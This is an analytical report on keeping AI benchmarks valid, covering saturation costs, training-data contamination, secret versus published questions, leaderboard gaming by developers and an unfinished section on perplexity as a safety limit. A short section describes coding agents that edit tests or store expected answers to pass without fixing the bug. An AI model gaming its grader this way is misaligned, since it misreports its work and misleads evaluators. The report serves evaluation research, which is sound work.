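Maintainers can write harder questions, add more questions, replace some every year or retire the test. The costs of these options differ most in how often they recur. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its maintainers test 50 models a year. Assume also that an ordinary new question costs $200, in line with the prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, and that a very hard one costs $2,000, close to the earlier estimate for EuroExec. Finally, assume that each answer costs 90 cents, roughly what Artificial Analysis paid to run Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5, its most expensive run at the time.

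| Remedy | One-off cost | Recurring cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 1,000 much harder questions | None beyond the recurring cost | $2 million every 18 months, or $1.3 million a year | Few people can write them |
| Add 3,000 questions of the same kind | $600,000 | $135,000 a year in extra testing | Doesn't help much near the ceiling |
| Replace a third of the questions every year | None beyond the recurring cost | $67,000 to $667,000 a year | New scores may not match old ones |
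| Retire the test | Almost none | None | Leaves a gap unless a successor exists |

(The figures are illustrative and leave out staff and checking.)

Adding questions to a benchmark helps distinguish scores most when they are in the middle of the range. About 660 questions can distinguish 93% from 90%, but distinguishing 99.2% from 99% takes about 17,000. Harder questions solve this problem but cost the most. Money may not be the only obstacle. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

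Replacing questions every year looks like the best default for a funder that wants a test to last. It spreads the cost evenly, and it lets maintainers match new questions to current models and compare them with old questions while both are in use. But LiveBench shows that replacement alone isn't enough. The top models' scores stay close together if the new questions are no better than the old ones at separating them.

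Akhtar and Reuel advise makers to set rules for revision and retirement when they design a benchmark. A workable rule could have maintainers check the questions that models still get wrong whenever the gap between the best and fifth-best models stays within the margin of error for two quarters in a row. If most of those questions are faulty, models have reached the real ceiling, and the maintainers would write harder questions or retire the test from rankings. If the questions are sound and scores are well below the ceiling, they would add questions or wait for better models. Whenever they changed the test, they would run several older models on both versions so that users could convert the scores. A grant could require such a rule and set aside enough money to carry it out, which would do more to address the neglect that Li and colleagues found than a promise of "maintenance" would.

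### When saturation is good news

A saturated test doesn't always need replacing. If a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined ability, scores bunched near the ceiling mean that models have mastered the task. That is particularly welcome for safety behaviour, but bad news for a dangerous ability. When every new car passes its brake test, governments don't make the test harder, because its purpose is to keep bad brakes off the road. Similarly, a sound test of whether chatbots give people the right emergency number could stay in use for years as a minimum standard, and its maintainers would pay only for running it and keeping the answers correct.

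A model with a near-perfect average score can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. When a model had to get everything in a family right, those five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

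Much of that wider spread comes from multiplying probabilities, since a model that is right 96% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 85% of the time. But the stricter figure is often the relevant one for safety. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time, and an attacker can phrase it in four independent ways, at least one attempt will succeed about 11% of the time. Maintainers can score an existing benchmark this way without replacing all its questions if they have related versions of each one.

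### Data that would settle the causes

Nobody yet knows how much of the rise in scores comes from better models and how much from other causes. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a paper on reasoning tests, attributes saturation to both improved ability and the likely presence of test questions in training data. Akhtar and Reuel think that repeated tuning to a fixed test also contributes, but their snapshot of 60 leaderboards can't separate these causes. A funder should pay for harder questions if models are simply getting better, but new questions of the same difficulty would be enough if models are adapting to the test.

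An experiment could separate real improvement from gains due to exposure to the public questions. The benchmark's makers would write two matched sets of questions, publish one and keep the other private. Each year they would test new models on the public set, previously unused questions from the private set, and newly written questions. Suppose the best score on both original sets is 40% at launch, and two years later it is 85% on the public set and 70% on the unused private questions. About 30 points of the rise on the public set would reflect real improvement, and about 15 would come from exposure. Models trained before the benchmark existed could help to check that the newly written questions are as hard as the original ones, since those models can't have seen either.

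Such a study would need every model's answer to every question, along with the date, tools and computing effort. Existing records are incomplete. A Stanford collection of results for Phan and colleagues' exam covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, but has answers for only 39% of the possible model-question pairs. Akhtar and Reuel would like a live monitor of saturation, but they say its main limitation is the poor quality of leaderboard data. Developers withdraw old models, so researchers can't always fill the gaps later. A benchmark's maintainers would therefore have to keep full records from the day it launches.

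## Whether hiding the test questions prevents contamination

Many benchmark makers keep their questions private without waiting for that kind of evidence. Hiding questions costs little, but it stops outsiders from checking them, so a funder needs to know how much it reduces contamination.

### How questions reach training data

The simplest route is a word-for-word copy online, like the nurse's forum post in the hospital example. Developers try to filter out such copies but miss some. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish that data. One dataset contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. (The team has since fixed the error.)

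A test question can also enter the training data reworded or translated, so that it shares no long run of words with the original. In one problem from GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. A tutoring website might replace James with Ana and the letters with three-page reports to two managers, and the answer would still be 624.

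A forum thread may also explain how to solve a test question without quoting it, and a program's release notes may describe the bug fix that a coding test asks for. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models, as another source of contamination. If the model that writes the text has learned a benchmark's questions, it can pass them on in a form that nobody recognises.

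Private questions can leak during the test. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer may record it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose candidates can remember only a little of what they read. The developer receives the questions without the answers, but it could pay experts to answer them. A contract can forbid training on the recorded questions, though the test's makers have no easy way to check whether the developer complies.

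Training on leaked questions can raise scores with little data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%, but this took almost 90 times as much data as the mix containing the benchmarks.

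Reworded questions may matter more, because they are common. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that are worded differently from a test question but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test from Codeforces, a programming competition site. A model that learns from such examples may be learning ordinary programming skills, so these figures don't measure the rate of cheating. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, which programmers often do in their own code.

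More worryingly, training on some of a test's questions can raise a model's scores on questions it never saw. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. They estimated that reworded test questions naturally make up about four in every 10,000 training examples. Even at that rate, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on MuSR versions didn't improve scores on a related test, which suggests that the model had learned MuSR's style rather than how to reason. But Olmo 3 was already doing little better than guessing on the related test, so that evidence is weak.

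If the result holds more widely, hiding test questions gives only limited protection against contamination. Suppose a benchmark's makers publish 500 questions and hide 500 of the same kind. A model that trains on the public questions may also improve on the hidden ones, even though none of them has leaked. Anyone comparing scores on the two sets would then mistake part of the gain for real improvement.

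### How to detect contamination

Developers mostly check for contamination by looking for text that the test questions and training data share. OpenAI searched for matching strings of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Such searches find copies but miss nearly all reworded ones. Spiesberger and colleagues tried these and other published methods on the duplicates they had found. The best single method detected 6.5% of them, and all the methods together detected 10.9% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP. Outsiders usually can't search at all, because few developers publish their training data.

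A benchmark's makers can also put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then exclude any page that contains the string from their training data. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on a marked page. The string doesn't prevent contamination if somebody copies a question without it or if developers don't filter for it.

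Outsiders can learn more from the dates when questions were written. A model can't have trained on questions written after its training data ended, so a sharp drop in its scores at that date suggests that it had seen the older ones. For example, Truong and colleagues recount that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older Codeforces problems and none of ten recent ones. Luck can't plausibly explain such a gap, but it could arise if the recent problems were harder, so the comparison depends on how closely the two sets match in difficulty.

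A twin test addresses this by imitating an existing benchmark with new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned one for GSM8k, called GSM1k, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the problems without help from AI, and others solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,205 passed this check and later ones.

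The researchers used three checks to show that the two tests were equally hard. When they mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2, which is too old to have trained on GSM8k, did about equally well on both.

Many of the models current in 2024 scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop, but the frontier models showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's own text tended to drop further, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it. But they could still do arithmetic, and Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems despite dropping by 6%.

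The frontier result doesn't rule out contamination. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. A twin test therefore measures how much exposure has raised a score, and a model that had memorised every answer could still pass if it could solve the problems without them. With about 1,200 questions in each test and scores near 70%, a gap of less than about 3.5 points could also be due to chance.

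School arithmetic no longer challenges frontier models. On a harder and more recent test, frontier models do show clear signs of exposure.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. A model has to fix a real bug in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company's safety framework counted a model's ability to do such work unaided towards a "medium" risk level, so errors in the benchmark could affect safety decisions.

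In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty grading and contamination, which people often treat as one problem.

Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so most correct solutions failed. Other tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 faulty ones are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

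Faulty grading lowers scores, while contamination raises them. Here the faults helped reveal the contamination, because a model that passes an unfair test probably has information that the task description doesn't contain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for about 6 points of its score. One required a specific new setting in Django, a tool for building websites, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning identified roughly which later version of Django had introduced it.

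OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the description word for word. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's identification code.

OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. It may also have had a commercial motive for wanting to retire the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source ones. But OpenAI's own model also recited fixes, and the recited fixes are strong evidence of contamination regardless of who found them.

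OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its probe had found fewer and milder cases of exposure there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to the same test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes faulty grading again, not leaks, which shows that a benchmark can resist contamination fairly well and still be unreliable.

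### What openness and secrecy each protect

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and anyone else could have done the same. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit's estimate that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Publishing tasks makes faults easier to find but doesn't ensure that anyone fixes them. If all the tasks had been secret, users would have depended on Scale AI, which released the benchmark, to find and disclose the faults.

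Truong and colleagues compare two benchmark collections, Stanford's HELM and Scale AI's SEAL. HELM covers 42 kinds of task and publishes nearly everything, including the questions, the models' answers and the scoring code. Anyone can rerun it, but a developer can also train on it. Its medical version withholds some items to protect patients' privacy. SEAL keeps its questions secret and may exclude a model whose developer could have seen them through earlier queries. This protects better against leaks, but outsiders can't examine the questions that a model got wrong or confirm that none has leaked.

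Users of SEAL also have to trust a company that sells training data to the developers whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues worry that the data clients buy may contain tasks similar to those in the tests. The MuSR experiment suggests that a client's model could score higher after practising a test's style, even without seeing any of its questions. Questions hidden from the public may still be available to a developer, as OpenAI's access to FrontierMath showed.

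As a compromise, they propose that a benchmark's makers hide its content (the questions, answers and scoring rule) but publish its design (what the test should measure and the evidence that it does). They cite the SAT and NIST's long-running face-recognition tests as examples. NIST keeps its test images secret, often even after an evaluation, but it publishes its procedures and detailed reports on errors, and any company can take part.

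Economic theory offers some support for hiding the scoring rule as well. In one model that Truong and colleagues review, an examiner announces two possible sets of weights without revealing which will be used. A safety benchmark could do this by announcing that either privacy or refusals will count double, without saying which. A developer that dislikes risk then has to work on both. But hiding the rule would make faults like those in SWE-bench harder to find, because many of them were in the tests used for grading. The benchmark's makers could reduce this problem by publishing the rule after the results.

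*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, by contrast, argues that evaluators should publish the questions, test conditions and every model's answers whenever law and ethics allow. A total score can't show whether a rise comes from better models, leaked questions or questions that have become too easy, but a record of each answer can help distinguish these causes. The paper acknowledges that publication may cause contamination but argues that this problem is manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly checked scores.

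A benchmark's maintainers could keep its questions hidden and still let outsiders catch many errors. For example, they could publish a table showing each question's subject and which models answered it correctly. If weak models get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, the answer key may be faulty, and an outside expert could ask to inspect that question under a confidentiality agreement. This would work less well for detecting a biased choice of questions, because outsiders would need to read a large sample to judge that properly.

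### Secret questions and public methods

*The Benchmark Ceiling* reaches much the same compromise by extending its equation for wear. Esposito and Zhang assume that publishing live questions raises δ, the yearly loss, because the questions leak and developers tune their models to them. They also assume that publishing the methods raises A, the yearly renewal, because benchmark makers who answer to outsiders do better work. Independence from the companies under test raises A in the same way.

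Suppose δ is 30% when the questions are secret and 50% when they are public, and A is 30 units a year when the methods are public and 20 when they are secret. The benchmark's validity settles where the yearly loss equals the renewal, at A divided by δ:

| Questions | Methods and governance | Yearly loss (δ) | Yearly renewal (A) | Long-run validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Public | 30% | 30 | 100 |
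| Secret | Secret | 30% | 20 | 67 |
| Public | Public | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| Public | Secret | 50% | 20 | 40 |

With these illustrative numbers, the combination Esposito and Zhang recommend does best, but this follows from the assumptions. They didn't measure either effect. Their equation also leaves out the main benefit of open questions, which is that outsiders can find the faulty ones. If repairs prompted by outsiders raised A from 30 to 50, the fully public benchmark would settle at 100 too. Their advice therefore suits a benchmark whose keeper checks its questions thoroughly, but it is riskier for one that relies on users to report mistakes, as most academic benchmarks do.

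Akhtar and Reuel found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but they compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, so they could have missed even a very large benefit from secrecy. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a random draw of four from the 60 would give that result about 6% of the time.

Saturation is also different from contamination. A perfectly secret test still saturates when the leading models all become good at it, and a leak can make a test look less saturated. Suppose five models would each score 60% on a clean test, but one of them has trained on the questions and scores 75%. The gap between the best and fifth-best models grows from zero to 15 points, so the test appears to separate the models well even though its ranking is now wrong. Akhtar and Reuel's result is a reason not to expect a private test to stay hard for longer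 than a public one, but it gives a funder very little evidence about whether contamination has inflated the scores. They themselves suggest rotating hidden sets of questions as one way to keep a benchmark useful.

### Replacing questions and publishing the old ones

A benchmark can have some of the benefits of both secrecy and publication if its makers keep the questions secret while they are in use and publish them afterwards. GSM1k was a one-off version of this. Zhang and colleagues promised to release the problems by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%. They also held back a few extra problems to detect whether the others had leaked through developers' servers. A much higher score on the problems a model had received than on the reserve would have revealed a leak. The dataset now has a public page, Scale AI's *gsm1k*, on the platform Hugging Face.

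According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a research team updates LiveBench's questions monthly, tests models on them and publishes them after the evaluation. A developer can train on the old questions, but the next round contains new ones. Outsiders can check the published questions for errors and bias, but only after people have used the scores.

Somebody has to pay the team for as long as the benchmark runs. At the $200 a question assumed earlier, 100 new questions a month would cost $240,000 a year before any testing or checking. Users have to trust one group to choose fair questions, not to share them with a favoured developer, and to keep the work going. Wohnig and colleagues criticise LiveBench for depending on its creators' goodwill. Replacing questions doesn't stop a model from learning the style of the published ones, so the team has to vary the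 kind of question as well as the wording.

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, which would spread the work among many people. A prototype is already online. Suppose a pharmacist wants to contribute 40 questions about drug interactions. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The pharmacist registers with a verifiable identity, such as a hospital email address, and pays a deposit.
2. The pharmacist writes the questions and a program that scores the answers, then lodges a hash of both. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Anyone who later sees the file can confirm that it hasn't changed, but nobody can work out the questions from the code.
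3. A central server has every registered model answer the questions once, and the pharmacist records the answers and scores.
4. At least three randomly assigned reviewers see small samples of the questions, as images that are hard to copy, and rate the test from −1 to 2. Ratings from reviewers with better reputations count for more.
5. The server gives the test a weight in the overall ranking, based mostly on the ratings and partly on the pharmacist's own reputation.
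6. As newer tests arrive, the server retires those with no weight and then the oldest ones. It publishes each retired test in full, with the models' answers and the reviews.

The weight in step 5 is 0.7 times the average rating plus 0.3 times a reputation term. That term is the contributor's reputation score divided by 100, capped at 2. If the average rating is 1.5 and the pharmacist's reputation score is 100, the weight is 1.35. If the average rating were −1, the weight would be negative, so the server would set it to zero and the test wouldn't count.

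PeerBench has more people to pay than LiveBench. Contributors and reviewers need some reward, and somebody has to run the server and pay for computing. Wohnig and colleagues suggest NIST, MLCommons or a new nonprofit as the host, with modest fees from those who submit models and public money to help academics take part. PeerBench would also keep cheaters' deposits, but if the rules work, hardly anyone will cheat, so fees and public funds would have to cover nearly all the costs.

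It also replaces trust in one team with smaller amounts of trust in many people. The hash proves that the pharmacist didn't change the questions, but it can't show whether the pharmacist sold them to a developer. Reviewers can see one another's ratings, and their reputations depend on agreeing with the consensus, so a reviewer who alone notices that an answer is dangerously wrong would lose standing for pointing it out, at least until the test became public.

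Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that timing also causes problems. A contributor who writes a test after a model comes out can tailor it to raise or lower that model's score. It is fairest to write the questions before any of the models appear, test all the models at once and never use the questions again. But then developers have to wait for the next round, contributors have to keep producing good questions, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. The prototype prioritizes testing models as soon as they arrive.

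The prototype also sends its questions to the developers' servers, so developers could still obtain them, as they could in every private test of a commercial model. Wohnig and colleagues' full proposal would prevent this by running each model in a sealed environment that the evaluators control. The developer would have to supply its model in a protected form, and both sides would have to trust whoever ran the environment. The sealed environment is probably worth paying for when testing dangerous abilities, because the questions themselves may be hazardous. For most other tests, it would be cheaper to assume that a question is no longer secret once a developer's server has received it, and to budget for a replacement.

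## How developers and models game benchmarks, and which rules limit it

Fresh, secret questions keep a developer from training on the answers, but developers can raise scores in other ways. A developer can train its model on tasks that closely resemble the test. It can submit 20 versions of the model and publish only the best result. It can run 30 benchmarks and announce only the five with the best results, or choose test conditions that favor its model. A model can also score higher than it should by exploiting a flaw in the grading program, whether or not its developer intended that. A rule that stops one of these practices often doesn't prevent the others.

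### Training towards a test

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* calls the extreme case of gaming "benchmaxxing", in which developers prioritize high scores while their models lag in the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. Outsiders can rarely prove it, because the same training can improve both the score and the ability. Branford and Kraft, for example, repeat a common suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks.

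In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how such training can affect results on Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes (then called Chatbot Arena). They trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. An AI judge then compared each copy with a small Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, barely changed.

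LMArena rightly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would rise on Arena itself. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the gain was hollow, since training on chat data wouldn't normally teach a model more facts. But the experiment does show that a developer with plenty of Arena data can quickly improve a model's performance on the kind of prompt Arena's users write.

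### Submitting many versions

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all equally good. A leaderboard estimates each one's level from a limited number of votes, so the scores vary randomly, typically by about 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will on average be about 15 points above the true level:

expected best score = true level + k × random variation

The multiplier k depends only on the number of versions, if the errors follow a normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten.

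| Versions tested | Multiplier (k) | Expected gain from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

On Arena's scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of direct votes. A user would hardly notice the difference, but it could move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena answered that the difference was only noise, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But a developer can still benefit from noise if it can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one.

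The study used about two million Arena votes and covered 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, the researchers collected random comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, in the period before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google, but none to a university. Models sometimes answer this question incorrectly, so the counts are approximate. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show Cohere's model to users less often than rival models.

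The paper's simulated estimate of the benefit is shaky. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, an amount the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies random variation of about 5 points per version, which is plausible for that many votes.

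The two sides also disagree about what counts as a distortion. Suppose the ten versions differ in how much voters like them, typically by 20 points, and the random variation is still 10 points. The best score will then be about 34 points above the average version's. About 27 of those points reflect a real difference and 7 are luck. LMArena regards the real part as a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a rival who submits only one version has no chance to select the best of several.

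LMArena said that any provider could test several versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere's researchers said they learned of the practice only when they complained about how rarely their model appeared, which would have given an advantage to competitors that already knew about it.

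Developers that test more versions also receive more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. This data is useful for training models to do well on Arena because some prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

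### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that Maverick, a Llama 4 model, ranked second on Arena. The version on Arena was an "experimental chat version". It fell to fifth when Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

Arena's rules did not forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name but hadn't made clear that the score didn't apply to the model people could download. Arena said Meta should have explained that it had customised the model to please human voters (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then tested the downloadable model, which ranked below several older rivals. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes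 a user who found it in 32nd place.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If the 27 versions were equally good, luck could account for about 20 points at most, so it probably explains little of the fall from second place to 32nd. Meta had tested one model and released another. A rule requiring the two to be identical would have prevented this, but a limit on submissions wouldn't have.

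### What Arena changed

LMArena revised its rules in May 2025 (LMArena, 2025). If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July.

Under Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every score from anonymous testing is "preliminary" after the model's release, however many versions the developer tried. This is broader than the earlier rule, but vaguer about when the label is removed, since it requires only "enough" fresh votes. If a model makes its debut on Arena, the developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released model differs from the tested one, which deals with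 much of the Llama 4 problem.

New votes remove the luck from a model's score only if Arena counts just the votes cast after release. If Arena pools them with the earlier votes, an 11-point bonus from 3,000 early votes will still add about 7 points after 2,000 new ones.

Arena still sets no fixed limit on the number of versions and shares the results of unreleased ones only with their developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Willison complained that Arena avoided this point in its first response to the paper, and argued that publishing the scores would also show how reliably a company builds good models. Customers might want to know, for example, if a company needed 27 attempts to produce one strong version.

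### Choosing which results to report

A company can mislead people with accurate scores by publishing only the benchmarks on which its model leads. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which one scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about ten, so both companies can publish about ten wins and no losses.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, looked for signs of such selection in the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

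Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once used it to illustrate "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A customer comparing two companies' "reasoning" scores may therefore be comparing different skills.

Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A company that writes a test after building a model can easily favour that model's strengths, even by accident. But developers sometimes make tests that the whole field adopts, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, so a benchmark shouldn't be rejected just because a developer wrote it.

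None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the more technical documents where developers usually report such results, so this finding shows what companies advertise rather than what they test. The study also shows that customers can seldom compare models from announcements, but it can't show how often a developer hid a bad score. Nobody outside the companies knows which results they left out, and some of the variation in the benchmarks they report has innocent causes, such as a specialised product or a new ability that older tests don't cover.

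### Choosing the test setup

A test's setup includes its instructions, the software that runs the model, and the tools and computing power the model may use. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Astra therefore looks 21 points better than Fable or about 9 points worse, depending on which of Astra's scores one uses.

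Adapting a test setup is not cheating if the developer discloses it. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software may care more about its adapted score of 100%. A regulator should too if the test measures a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker would also adapt the setup. The adapted score would be misleading only if it were compared with Fable's standard score as if the conditions were equal.

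How makers select questions can favour some models even if nobody intends it. Wohnig and colleagues object that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that a chosen group of models had failed. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of 1,000 candidate questions, and which ones A can answer is unrelated to which ones B can. If the makers keep the 500 that A fails, A scores zero and B scores about 50%, although they are equally good. This filter must explain part of both the exam's very low early scores and their later rise.

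### Models that exploit the grader

Grading programs for coding agents usually run tests on the agent's work. If an agent asked to fix a bug can edit those tests, it can make them pass without fixing the bug. An agent asked to speed up a program might instead store the expected answers and return them instantly. Training that rewards passing tests also rewards passing them dishonestly, so it can teach a model to look for flaws in the grading even if the developer never wanted this.

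A few flaws can distort a ranking. Suppose two agents can each honestly solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and 10% of the tasks have a grader that an agent can fool. If only one agent fools these graders when it can't solve the task, it will score 64% and the other will score 60%.

Before releasing Terminal-Bench, its makers tried to exploit their own tasks, which is probably the best single precaution. They can also keep the grading code where the agent can't reach it and read a sample of the agents' records. Outside audits will catch some of the remaining exploits. In October, Stewart (2026) announced Epoch AI's benchmark auditing initiative in *The Epoch Brief*.

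Maintainers who find an exploit should remove the points it earned and publish the incident. A model's good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret when the model may know it is being tested, but an agent that rewrites its own grader has given direct evidence of bad behaviour. That evidence is lost if the maintainers only repair the task and rerun it.

### What gaming costs investors

Investors also use benchmark scores, which gives developers one reason to game benchmarks. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines the connection between benchmarks and AI funding.

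A simple example, which is not Chan's model, shows how gaming a benchmark can misdirect investment. Suppose 20 of 100 AI start-ups have a valuable new method, and an investor can fund 20 companies. All 20 good companies pass a benchmark, and so do 8 of the other 80, by luck. If the investor picks at random among the 28 that pass, about 14 of the 20 investments will go to good companies. If the benchmark is easy to game and 40 of the other 80 pass, only about 7 investments will go to good companies, and about half of the money that would have funded innovation will go to ordinary companies instead.

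Good companies also lose, because some can't raise money even though their scores are honest. Investors who notice the problem may ignore scores and back famous founders, which makes it harder for unknown teams to prove themselves. So investors have their own reason to help pay for trustworthy tests, although those who already own shares in a company with a flattering score may not be eager for a better test.

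### When a score becomes a safety limit

Developers normally want high scores, but if a score limits what they may build or release, they have a reason to want a low one.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

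Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next token, which may be part of a word). If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N )

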